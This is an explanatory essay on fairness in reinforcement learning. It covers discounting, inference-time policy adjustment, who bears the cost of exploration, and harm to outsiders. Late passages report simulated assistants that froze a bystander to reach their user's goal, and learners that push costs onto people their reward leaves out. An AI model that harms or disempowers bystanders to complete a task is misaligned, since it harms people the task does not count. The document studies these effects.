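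If a process never ends, the totals can grow without limit and no finite memory can hold them all. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving less weight to older events. For example, a policy could multiply each person's total by 0.9 before adding the latest benefit. If a person receives a benefit of at most 1 per round, their total can never exceed 10. But people gradually lose their claim to compensation, since a benefit they missed 20 rounds ago counts for only 12% of its original value.

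### Adjusting a finished policy

An institution may decide on a fairness goal only after it has trained a policy. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, August 2026) presents QFair, which adjusts such a policy without retraining it. The original policy maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. QFair adds a second neural network, a critic, which estimates how much each action will add to the final Gini score.

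The critic takes as input the state and how much each person has received so far. If Ann has 10 and Ben has 2, giving the next unit to Ben raises the Gini score more than giving it to Ann, and swapping their totals reverses this. The critic learns from trajectories that the original policy generates with some random actions mixed in. Its reward at each step is the change in the Gini score, so these rewards add up to the final score.

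QFair then changes the original policy π as follows:

π′(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(λQ(s, R, a))

Here R is the list of rewards so far, Q is the critic's estimate, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the original policy serves Ann 90% of the time and Ben 10%. If λQ is 2 higher for serving Ben than for serving Ann, the probability of serving Ben rises to about 45%. Setting λ to 0 restores the original policy.

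Siddique, Li and colleagues tested QFair in three simulations. In the otter and abalone problem, it produced the most even populations. The other two simulations were a four-room task, in which an agent collects three kinds of resources in a maze, and a harvest task, in which it gathers four crops that regrow at different rates. Unevenness below is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 0 when all returns are equal.

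| Task and policy | Total reward | Unevenness | Lowest return | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, ordinary PPO | 290 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 263 |
| Four rooms, PPO with QFair | 296 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 208 |
| Four rooms, PPO trained for Gini | 280 | 0.29 | 57 | 146 |
| Harvest, ordinary PPO | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Harvest, PPO with QFair | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Harvest, PPO trained for Gini | 483 | 0.28 | 52 | 203 |

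QFair reduced unevenness in both tasks, but it barely helped the worst-off resource or crop. The lowest return also stayed below 0.4 when Siddique, Li and colleagues combined QFair with two other algorithms. Training PPO for the Gini score from the start raised the lowest return to over 50, but reduced the total reward by 3% in the four-room task and 31% in the harvest task. One likely reason QFair helped the worst-off so little is that it can only multiply the original policy's probabilities, so an action that the original policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. The critic also has little data on rare actions.

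Ordinary PPO was supposed to maximise the total in the harvest task, so a 15% improvement means that it had not found the best policy for its own objective. The higher total therefore doesn't show that fairness can be achieved without giving up some of the best possible total.

The paper also treats the two welfare objectives as equivalent. Siddique, Li and colleagues say they want to maximise the welfare of expected returns, but their theorem shows that the critic's rewards add up to the expected welfare of actual returns. The two can differ, as in the coin-toss example. A new welfare function also changes the critic's rewards, so the institution would have to train a new critic even though it could keep the policy.

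### Comparing returns and choosing the function

A welfare function is meaningful only if people's returns are comparable. Suppose Ann gets 10 and Ben gets 2 under one policy, and each gets 5 under another. Recording Ben's returns in units five times as large changes his 2 to 0.4 and his 5 to 1. The Gini scores become 3.6 for the unequal policy and 2.33 for the equal one, so the ranking reverses even though nothing has changed for Ann or Ben.

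The Nash product avoids this problem because changing the units of one person's returns multiplies every policy's score by the same number. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* recommends it for its axiomatic properties. But its ranking of policies can depend on the zero point from which returns are measured. If Ann and Ben each start with 10 and the designer includes this in their returns, the unequal policy scores 20 × 12 = 240 and the equal one 15 × 15 = 225, which reverses their ranking. Adding 10 to everyone's return would not change the ranking under the Gini function.

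Measuring benefits in the same currency doesn't make them comparable, because a $500 loan may matter far more to someone with no savings than to someone with substantial savings. Reuel and Ma point out that one version of the impartiality condition assumes that all users are identical. A designer can give priority to people with greater needs, but then has to decide how much priority each need deserves.

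Someone also has to choose the function. Maximizing the minimum return favors returns of 2 and 1.1 over returns of 100 and 1, so a person who is very hard to help can determine the policy for everyone. Maximizing the sum allows any loss to one person if others gain more. The Gini weights lie between these extremes, but small technical choices can make them heavily favor the worst-off. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer halved the weight at each step from the worst-off user to the best-off, so with 16 computers, the eight best-off together get about 0.4% of the total weight.

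Cousins and colleagues argue that algorithm designers should not decide what fairness means, and would ideally leave this to society, including governments and the affected groups. Alamdari and colleagues instead emphasise the need for a trained expert in the field who acts in good faith. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) presents a method that learns a set of fair policies for different preferences instead of a single policy. A public body could then compare what each policy would give to each group, which is easier to debate than a list of weights. It would still have to decide how much one group should give up for another, as developers do when they combine many people's ratings to train a chatbot.

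## Who bears the cost of exploration

Exploration puts some people at risk, often without their knowledge, to benefit others. A patient who takes a drug dose whose effects are uncertain helps doctors treat later patients, who share none of that risk.

### Experiments on users

Websites have long tested changes on their users. In an ordinary test, employees choose two versions of a page, show each to some visitors and study the results. A bandit algorithm itself chooses what to try and on whom, and it may keep experimenting indefinitely. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) called this "autonomous experimentation". Companies were already trying it on a massive scale, and Bird and colleagues thought the ethical questions were urgent because they concerned services that whole populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare.

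They considered three principles: respect for persons, which means protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, which means keeping their risk low; and justice, which means distributing the risk fairly. The Belmont Report set out these principles in 1979, and they guide medical research in the United States. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor argues that social media and generative AI constantly subject people to experiments without such institutional checks. Taylor's examples include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, whose residents cannot easily refuse. On the page for *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, the Microsoft project behind the 2016 paper, the researchers wrote that there was very little debate, even among scientists, about how such experiments affect people.

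All three principles are hard to apply to an algorithm that explores. A navigation app can't easily ask a driver's permission before each uncertain route, and if it lets people opt out, it will learn least about the groups that opt out most. It also can't measure the risk of an action before anyone has tried it. Even if everyone consents and the average risk is low, one group may do most of the exploring.

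### Two bridges

The merit rule described earlier protects the people a learner chooses among, such as loan applicants. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) instead studied the users a learner serves, and asked whether a large group of users can make it serve a small group worse.

They define minority regret as the part of total regret that falls on the minority. The group externality is the minority regret when the algorithm serves only the minority, minus the minority regret when it serves everyone, so it is negative if the minority loses more with the majority present. In their model, people do not compete with each other, and each option has the same average reward whoever takes it. The same policy is therefore best for everyone, so any harm must come from the learning process.

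Their example is a navigation app whose users all drive to the same place over one of two bridges:

| Starting point | Group | Share of users | Number per million | Bridges they can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Majority | 95% | 950,000 | Top |
| B | Minority | 0.25% | 2,500 | Top or bottom |
| C | Minority | 4.75% | 47,500 | Bottom |

Only the people who start at B have a choice. Suppose that a driver arrives on time 50% of the time over one bridge and 49.9% over the other, and that the app doesn't know which bridge is better. It uses LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm that is optimistic about uncertain options. For each bridge, LinUCB calculates

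average reward so far + f/√n

where n is the number of trips over that bridge and f sets how strongly the algorithm favours uncertainty. It then sends the driver over the bridge with the higher score. For a million users, Raghavan and colleagues' theorem requires f to be at least about 7.4.

When the app serves everyone, it soon has far more data on the top bridge. By the end, the top bridge has about 950,000 trips and a bonus of 0.008, while the bottom bridge has about 50,000 trips and a bonus of 0.033. The difference between the bonuses is about 25 times the real difference between the bridges, so the app sends drivers from B over the bottom bridge. When the app serves only the minority, drivers from C still make 47,500 trips over the bottom bridge, but the top bridge gets at most 2,500. The top bridge's bonus is then at least 0.149, compared with 0.034 for the bottom bridge, so the app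 sends drivers from B over the top bridge.

If the top bridge is better, adding the majority's data therefore sends drivers from B to the worse bridge. The majority's data is accurate, but it reduces the app's uncertainty about the top bridge, and an optimistic algorithm favors the more uncertain option. If the bottom bridge is better, this tendency helps the minority, and the app sends them to the worse bridge when it lacks the majority's data. In both cases, Raghavan and colleagues prove that LinUCB's minority regret grows like √T over T users in the run that sends the minority to the worse bridge, and stays below a fixed limit in the other run.

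The harm in the example is small. With a million users, 2,500 people have a choice and the bridges differ by 0.001, so the total loss is at most about 2.5 units of reward, or 2 or 3 extra late arrivals in a group that would otherwise arrive on time about 1,250 times. The example sets the difference between the bridges at 1/√T, so the loss per person shrinks as the number of users grows. With 100 million users, 250,000 people would have a choice and would lose at most 25 units in total.

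### Why no algorithm gets the better of both

An ideal app would have to know already which bridge is better, so that it could ignore the majority's data when the top bridge is better and use them when the bottom one is. After 47,500 trips, the measured on-time rate for the bottom bridge has a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points, more than twice the real difference of 0.1. The records look nearly the same whichever bridge is better, so any algorithm must behave nearly the same way in both cases. Whichever bridge it sends most drivers from B over, they lose when the other one is better.

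Raghavan and colleagues prove that if each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm, including those that ignore the majority, has an expected minority regret that grows at least like √T. The theorem gives only a growth rate, and the loss that its proof guarantees for a million users is about 0.002 units, compared with about 1.25 from tossing a coin for each driver from B. The result refutes the assumption that more data can't hurt anyone, but it doesn't show that the harm is serious.

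Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" because it depends on a fixed number of users. If the difference between the bridges stays the same while users keep arriving, the app eventually finds the better bridge, and in the long run the majority's data can only help. But if the bridges differed by only 0.1 percentage points, the difference between LinUCB's bonuses would stay larger than that until roughly a billion people had used the app. About 50,000 users would be enough if the bridges differed by ten percentage points.

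### When varied data replace experiments

Deliberate exploration also creates a conflict between current and future users, since each user would prefer the option that looks best at the time. A greedy algorithm always chooses that option, so it never gives one user a worse-looking option to benefit later ones. But it can keep repeating a mistake, like the lender that refused everyone it underestimated. Raghavan and colleagues show that a greedy algorithm avoids this problem if the data vary enough.

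Suppose the app predicts travel time from features such as distance, traffic lights and lanes. The app can learn from trips on many different routes how much each feature matters, and then predict the time for a route that few people have taken. If a new route's features are halfway between those of two familiar routes, the app can estimate its travel time by averaging theirs. The proof extends this idea to show that, with varied data, the greedy algorithm has enough information to reconstruct what any exploring algorithm would have seen over fewer rounds.

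The theorem compares a greedy algorithm, which updates its estimates after each batch of Y users, with any other algorithm. The greedy algorithm's minority regret is at most about Y × R, plus a term that hardly depends on the number of users. Here R is the other algorithm's minority regret with the majority present or without it, whichever is lower. This does not conflict with the impossibility result, because the two-bridge example has no variation. Each route there is either "top" or "bottom", and a trip over one bridge gives no information about the other.

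The condition is hard to meet because every feature of every option must contain some independent random variation, which a yes-or-no feature such as a past bankruptcy can't have in the required form. The batches must also grow as the variation shrinks. If its standard deviation is ρ, Y must be at least on the order of 1/ρ², ignoring logarithmic factors, or 100 when ρ is 0.1. The guarantee would then allow the minority to lose 100 times as much as under the better alternative. It also holds only on average over many possible worlds, so it doesn't protect the minority in each one.

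Two of the theorem's other assumptions fit lending badly. The reward must depend on the features in the same linear way for everyone, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where income predicts repayment differently in two groups. Every action must also produce informative data, but a lender that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid. A greedy lender can therefore still keep following a poor policy, however varied its applicants are.

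### Free riders

When one learner explores, others may benefit without exploring themselves. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) compares a learner that relies on its own experience with a free rider that can also watch another learner. A good learner working alone has regret that grows like log t over t rounds, so it doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. A free rider's regret can stay below a fixed limit forever if the learner it watches tries every option often enough. In simple bandits, the free rider may not need to see the other learner's rewards, because if that learner does well over time, the option it chooses most often is probably the best one.

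Diners free ride when they choose a restaurant by its reviews, but this is harder for people with unusual needs. In one version of the model, each diner gives different weights to features such as noise and suitability for vegetarians. Jung and colleagues prove that free riding works in this version if the free rider knows other diners' ratings and weights, and if the free rider's own weights are a suitable combination of theirs. But if nobody else cares about vegetarian food, a vegetarian can't learn about it from their ratings and has to try the restaurants. A minority may therefore do its own exploring while members of the majority learn from one another.

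### Dividing the burden by bargaining

Baek and Farias show that the burden can fall unevenly even when two groups help each other. Suppose groups A and B can both use option 1, which has an average reward of 0. Group A can also use option 2, which averages 0.5, and group B can also use option 3, which averages 0.7. Option 1 is worse for everyone, but the learner has to try it to find out. Each trial gives up an average reward of 0.5 if it is run on group A, or 0.7 if it is run on group B.

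If an option is worse by Δ, the learner needs to try it about 2 log T/Δ² times over T rounds to be confident enough that it is worse (with normally distributed rewards of variance 1). Group A on its own needs 8 log T trials and loses 4 log T in reward. Group B on its own needs about 4.1 log T trials and loses 2.86 log T. If the groups share their data, 8 log T trials in total are enough for both. The total loss is smallest if A makes all of these trials, because A loses less than B on each one. Group A then loses as much as it would on its own, while B loses almost nothing.

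Standard optimistic algorithms produce this result by default. The upper estimate for option 1 rises slowly while nobody tries that option. When the estimate passes 0.5, the algorithm gives option 1 to someone in A, and the new result lowers the estimate. The estimate therefore hardly ever reaches 0.7, the level at which someone in B would have to try option 1. Baek and Farias prove that under every policy with the lowest possible long-run regret, the group with the lowest-valued best option gains nothing from sharing data.

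Their remedy is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains. A group's gain is the regret it avoids compared with learning alone, so learning alone counts as zero gain. If B makes a share q of the trials, A gains 4q and B gains 2.86 − 5.6q, both multiplied by log T. The product is highest when B makes about 26% of the trials. Their algorithm estimates these shares as it learns, and gives an uncertain option to a member of a group only if that group has made less than its share of the trials.

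Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead minimise the largest regret of any group. Their algorithm spreads the trials of uncertain options across groups, and asks less of the groups for which those options look much worse. In the example, the largest regret is smallest when both groups lose the same amount. The long-run losses under each rule, as multiples of log T, are:

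| Rule | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargaining | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Both fair rules make sharing worthwhile for A and increase total regret by about 10% to 17%. But minimising the largest regret can leave a group worse off than it would be alone, which Nash bargaining rules out. For example, if option 2 were worth 0.2 and option 3 were worth 0.9, minimising the largest regret would give each group a regret of about 8.2 log T, although B's regret on its own would be only 2.2 log T.

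Blanchard and Goyal's result covers any number of rounds, whereas Baek and Farias's covers the long run. It also shows that if 100 groups have all their options in common, cooperation can cut each group's worst-case regret to about a tenth of what it would be alone, but if they have none in common, cooperation can't reduce it at all. However, over T rounds, the algorithm's worst-case regret is only guaranteed to be within a factor of (log T)² of the best possible, ignoring constants. At a million rounds, that factor is about 190.

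Baek and Farias also applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can differ tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients to build a model in which a learner chooses between low, medium and high doses. The table gives the regret of three racial groups, again as multiples of log T:

| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
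| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

When total regret is lowest, group C carries 90% of the burden and gains little from the other groups' data. Bargaining reduces its share to 68% and raises total regret by only 1%. These figures were calculated from a fitted model, and no patient received a dose this way. The loss from bargaining can also be larger. In one family of random problems, bargaining gave up a median of 7% of the possible reduction in regret with three groups and under 2% with fifty. In another, where the groups' options were much less alike, it gave up between 33% and 52%.

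When the same patients are divided by age, bargaining moves some of the burden to people aged 70 and over, whose regret rises from 23.2 to 29.3. The calculation treats a wrong dose as equally bad for everyone, although serious bleeding may be more dangerous for an older patient. The groups also don't negotiate with each other. An algorithm divides the burden on their behalf, which addresses whether the division is just but not whether the groups consent to it.

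Within each group, early patients also bear more of the burden than later ones. If regret grows like log T, about half of the total over a million rounds accumulates in the first thousand. The first 0.1% of patients would therefore bear about half of the burden, however the groups divide it.

### The cost of never exploring

If a lender never explores, the burden falls on the people it wrongly refuses. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* shows how this happens in a simulation based on US credit scores, with 80% white and 20% Black applicants. A new bank makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It first lends only to applicants above some cut-off score, then uses a model trained on the results to decide whom to approve.

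The experiment used 10,000 sampled scores for each cut-off between 500 and 800, and tested the resulting rules on a million applicants. Cut-offs of 650 or more produced essentially useless rules. Collecting more data above the cut-off would not have helped, because the bank had no data on anyone below it. Lower cut-offs could produce nearly optimal rules that were also fairer. The useless rules still satisfied demographic parity, so an auditor who checked only approval rates would have passed them.

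Retraining may not correct the problem. Many learning algorithms change a model only when it makes mistakes on its training data. If a bank is so strict that everyone it approves repays, it sees no mistakes, so its rule seems to be working and it has no reason to relax it. The paper proves that a bank that starts out too strict never reaches the best rule if each update approves only people the previous rule would have approved.

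The remedy is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The bank then weights each result by one divided by that chance. Suppose it normally refuses 1,000 low-scoring applicants a year, and now approves 5% of them at random. Each of these 50 borrowers stands for 20 applicants, so if 40 repay, the bank estimates that 800 of the 1,000 would repay. That 80% is above the 70% it needs, but the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the bank may want another year of data.

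The experiment could also go badly. If a repaid loan earns 0.3 and a default costs 0.7, and only 25 of the 50 borrowers repay, the bank loses 10 units. The other 25 now have defaults on their records, which may hurt them for years. The bank could take on more of the harm itself, for example by not reporting defaults on experimental loans to credit agencies.

Exploration doesn't have to disadvantage people who already qualify. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* proposes a "semi-logistic" policy, which always approves applicants whom the model expects to repay and randomises only among the rest. A bank could also avoid chance by approving every twentieth applicant below the cut-off. Randomisation is harder to accept in criminal justice, where full randomisation would mean releasing defendants by tossing a coin. The benefits may also come late. Lee and colleagues point out that in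 that paper's experiments, randomised policies overtook the deterministic one only at step 50. If a bank updated its model every quarter, that would take more than twelve years.

### Exploring where the model is uncertain

An exploratory loan burdens people somewhat differently from an uncertain dose or a slow bridge, because the applicant would otherwise have been refused and is better off if they repay. In the hiring study by Li, Raymond and Bergman, exploration also brought more interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants. Too little exploration can therefore be as unfair as too much.

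This is the reasoning behind the April 2026 paper by Lee and colleagues on unequal uncertainty. A group with a quarter as much data has confidence intervals about twice as wide, other things being equal. Suppose the cut-off for a loan is a 70% chance of repayment, and two applicants both have a predicted chance of 65%. If the margin of error is 4 points for the first and 8 for the second, a lender that explores where the interval includes the cut-off would lend only to the second.

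They compared five methods on 20,000 simulated applicants:

- approving by predicted repayment, with no exploration
- exploring at random among applicants who are neither clearly good nor clearly bad risks
- exploring mainly among those with better predicted chances
- exploring only where the confidence interval includes the cut-off
- training the model to count the estimated results of refused loans as well as the results of approved ones

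The lender knew every outcome in the first quarter and afterwards saw only the results of loans it made. In the main comparisons, the exploring methods set aside 5% of each quarter's applicants for exploration. That is about 100 people a quarter if there were ten quarters, or 125 a quarter if there were eight, the number in the paper's list of settings. The simulations varied how far the data understated one group's income or ability to repay.

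Exploring among applicants with better predicted chances was the most profitable method in nearly every condition. The lender that never explored earned less because it lacked data on the minority. This suggests some exploration can pay for itself, at least in a simulation where the lender starts with a full quarter of known outcomes.

The evidence for the fifth method is weaker. It reduced group differences most when the repayment labels were biased, and Lee and colleagues say that it did so at little or no cost in profit. However, it was the least profitable method throughout their wider set of experiments. Profits in the main comparison were between 6 and 7, so the method cost at most about a seventh of the profit there. The printed training formula also counts refusing a good borrower as a gain, although their definition of the lender's utility counts it as a loss. This conflict makes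 the results hard to interpret.

Lee and colleagues warn that a lender may also be liable for discriminatory decisions during exploration, even if the final policy is better for the group as a whole. They see the greatest difficulty when decisions have a high impact, when individual fairness is crucial, and when a system makes only a few decisions in a limited time.

No method worked best under every kind of bias. The fifth method was the least fair when the records distorted one group's income, and some forms of distortion left large differences between the groups under all five methods. A lender can learn who repays by making more loans to a group, but those loans don't correct an income figure that is wrong for the whole group.

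## Harm to people the reward leaves out

A navigation app can shorten its users' journeys by sending them down a quiet residential street. The residents may never have installed the app, yet they get the noise, the fumes and a longer wait to pull out of their drives. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) write that suburban roads in Los Gatos, California, are congested partly because routing algorithms recommend shortcuts that work badly once many drivers take them. They want developers to document such effects.

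An externality is an effect on someone whose interests a decision does not take into account. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) adds that the person had no say in the decision, and that the effect can also be good, as when education reduces crime. The two-bridge example above concerned harm between groups of users, all of whom the app was trying to serve, but the app's reward does not count residents at all.

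Suppose a diversion saves 300 drivers one minute each and delays 40 residents by ten minutes each. If the reward is minutes saved for users, here the drivers, the diversion earns 300, although drivers and residents together lose 100 minutes. A fairness audit might find nothing wrong, because every group of drivers could save the same amount of time. A supervised model that predicts the fastest route can cause the same harm. But a reinforcement learner searches for whatever raises its reward, and shifting a burden from users to outsiders raises it just as much as removing the burden.

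### Counting what others can do afterwards

The usual remedy is to add the outsiders to the objective:

new reward = α₁ × (own reward) + α₂ × (estimated effect on others' future returns)

With α₁ = 1, the diversion is worth 300 − 400α₂, so the app stops recommending it once α₂ is above 0.75.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, worked this out for an agent that shares a place with other people, such as a robot in a student kitchen. The others arrive after the robot has finished, and it can neither control them nor pay them to cooperate. During its task, the robot receives only its own reward, multiplied by α₁. On the last step, it also receives

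γ × α₂ × F(s′)

where s′ is the state it leaves behind and F scores other people's prospects in that state. To calculate F, the robot needs a list of possible value functions with a probability for each. A value function V gives the return that someone can expect from a given starting state. The list can stand for several people, or for several guesses about what one person wants. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients".

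They propose three versions of F: the average return, the lowest return, and an average that counts losses compared with the initial state but ignores gains. The choice matters. Suppose the robot has used a shared tool, and Ann, Ben and Cara are equally likely to need it next (the returns are fictional):

| Where the robot leaves the tool | Returns for Ann, Ben, Cara | Average | Lowest | Average ignoring gains |
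|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | 4, 4, 8 | 5.33 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Near Ann and Ben | 9, 9, 2 | 6.67 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Halfway | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.67 |

The best place differs under each version. Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where six agents played with a doll one after another. The averaging version put the doll near most of the agents, while the lowest-return version helped the agent furthest away. The version that ignored gains left the doll where it was, because moving it would have hurt one agent. A learner with an ordinary reward took the doll away.

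### Kitchens, keys and gardens

The main comparison tested three learners on four simulated kitchen tasks. The first had an ordinary reward. The second followed an earlier approach by Krakovna and colleagues and prepared for future tasks as if it would do them itself. The third, the considerate learner, took account of the next person's actual abilities, with both coefficients set to 1. The table gives the extra steps taken by the learner and then by the next person, relative to each doing their task from the initial state without considering anyone else.

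| Task | Ordinary reward | Next person assumed to be like the learner | Next person's actual abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the extra step was closing the fridge so that the remaining food didn't spoil. In the peanut task, the next person had an allergy, so the learner had to disinfect the kitchen instead of just wiping it. In the salt task, a tall learner that planned for itself put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter person took longer to reach it. In the cookie task, the learner switched on the oven for the next person.

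A small coefficient can be enough when helping reduces the agent's own reward only slightly. In a preprint of the same paper, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) let two agents work at the same time in a simulated workshop with only one key. Each step carried a penalty of 1, and the second agent received a further penalty of 100 if it failed to finish.

| Coefficient on the second agent | Learner's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
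|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the learner's reward by 1 and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 makes it worthwhile. If the coefficient is above 1, the learner waits and lets the other agent use the key first. This shifts a loss of 8 from the other agent to the learner and leaves the total unchanged.

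Larger coefficients can make the total worse. In another test, a gardener loses 20 whenever a passer-by walks through the garden. The learner walks around it when the coefficient on the gardener is 1. When the coefficient is 10, the learner loses 50 by building a fence to keep out the next walker, who then has to take the longer route too.

A coefficient can also be too small to make the learner accommodate the person with the fewest alternatives. In a mail-room test, the learner had to leave a key in one of three places, and its extra reward, scaled by the coefficient, depended on how many of five people could reach the key. With a coefficient of 1, it chose a nearby room that two of them could enter. With 5, it chose a room open to four. It walked to the common area, which all five could use, only when the coefficient was 25. Ignoring discounting, including the fifth person adds 20% of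 the coefficient to the reward, or 1 when the coefficient is 5 and 5 when it is 25.

All these tests took place in small grid worlds, and the learner usually knew exactly what the others valued. They show that the method works when those values are known, but finding them out is a separate problem that has to be solved first.

### Less harm, unequal shares

Taking an externality into account does not make the result fair, as an old example from the economist Arthur Pigou shows. Drivers choose between two roads. The first always costs a driver 1, in time or money. The second costs x, the share of drivers who use it. Since x is never more than 1, no driver can do better by taking the first road, so self-interested drivers all take the second, at a cost of 1 each.

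A driver on the variable road pays x but also slows the others by x in total, so the full cost of the trip is 2x. That equals the cost of the fixed road when x is ½. The average cost is

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x²

which is lowest at the same point, at 0.75. Half the drivers then pay 1 and the other half pay 0.5.

Now add residents on the variable road, who suffer harm of 0.5x per driver in the population:

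| What the routing counts | Share on the variable road | Drivers' costs | Drivers' average | Harm to residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver's own cost | 100% | All pay 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All drivers' costs | 50% | Half pay 1, half pay 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Drivers and residents | 25% | Three quarters pay 1, a quarter pay 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.94 |

As the routing takes more people into account, total harm falls, but the gap between drivers' travel costs grows from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. An auditor who tested only for equal travel costs would choose self-interested routing, which causes the most total harm of the three. No driver is better off under self-interested routing, because drivers on the fixed road have a travel cost of 1 in every case.

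The inequality matters more if the same people always get the slow road. An app that always sent group A down the slow road and group B down the other would minimise average travel time but fail any test of group parity. If drivers alternated between the roads, with half on each, everyone would average 0.75. A toll of 0.5 on the variable road would also make the drivers equally well off if the operator divided the revenue equally and money were worth the same to everyone. If money were worth more to poorer drivers, they would be more likely to end up on the slow road.

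*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a similar split between people and AI agents. In its experiment, 20 or 50 commuters chose between two identical roads, and everyone's journey took 60 minutes if they divided equally. When a message named the less crowded road, groups of 50 GPT agents averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that others might switch to that road, nearly all the agents avoided it, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

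Groups that included people did better overall because people increasingly took the empty road. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, for a group average of 71. Anyone who had sent an agent would have had the longer average trip. The agents were language models following instructions, not policies trained on the game, but the same inequality could arise wherever many copies of one policy share a resource.

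### Assistants and bystanders

Alamdari and colleagues included others' interests in the objective. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens without that step. They used PPO to train assistants for one simulated user in 5×5 grids that also contained a bystander, then measured the bystander's empowerment, meaning how strongly someone's actions affect what happens next. If four equally likely actions lead to four different states, empowerment is 2 bits, and if they all lead to the same state, it is 0. They counted a bystander as disempowered if empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

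Some assistants learned to increase the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped to reach it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
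| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a bigger difference to the harm done by more capable assistants, though these assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant's calculations already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

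In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander lost nothing. Any measure of externalities needs a baseline, and choosing one means deciding whether failing to help counts as harm.

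Yang and colleagues also added the bystander's empowerment to the objective, with the same weight as the user's. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward, so a company that adopted this objective would be selling its customers a less useful assistant to benefit other people.

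Another option is to change whom the agent serves. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of AI agents, each acting for one user, with a single agent acting for everyone. The teams produced worse group outcomes in every setting, even when the agents could communicate. In a personal-assistant task, the single agent fulfilled a particular request about twice as often as the teams did. This approach requires making outsiders users of the agent, which is possible when they are colleagues who share a calendar but harder when they are everyone who lives beside a road.

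### Who counts, and for how much

A reward that accounts for effects on others protects only the people its designer thought of. For a navigation app, these might include residents, cyclists, shopkeepers and patients waiting for an ambulance. The 2021 version of *Be Considerate* also mentions climate and waterways, but a river has no return of its own, so someone would have to define one for it.

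The designer then has to estimate what these people want. Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warn that wrong estimates could make the agent harmful. Averaging over possible needs can easily neglect rare ones. Suppose disinfecting the kitchen takes one extra step, which lowers the return by 1, and prevents a loss of 100 for someone with an allergy. If the estimated chance of an allergy is 5%, the expected benefit is 5 and the robot disinfects. If the estimate is 0.5%, the expected benefit is 0.5 and it doesn't. Maximizing the lowest possible return instead of the average protects the allergic person however unlikely the allergy is.

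Asking people directly creates a different problem, because residents who want less traffic have a reason to exaggerate. Using market prices would avoid this but could favour the rich. If traffic lowers house prices by 1%, it costs $10,000 per house on a street of million-dollar homes and $2,000 on a street of $200,000 homes. An app that minimised the total loss in dollars would send the cars down the cheaper street, even if the residents of both streets suffered equally.

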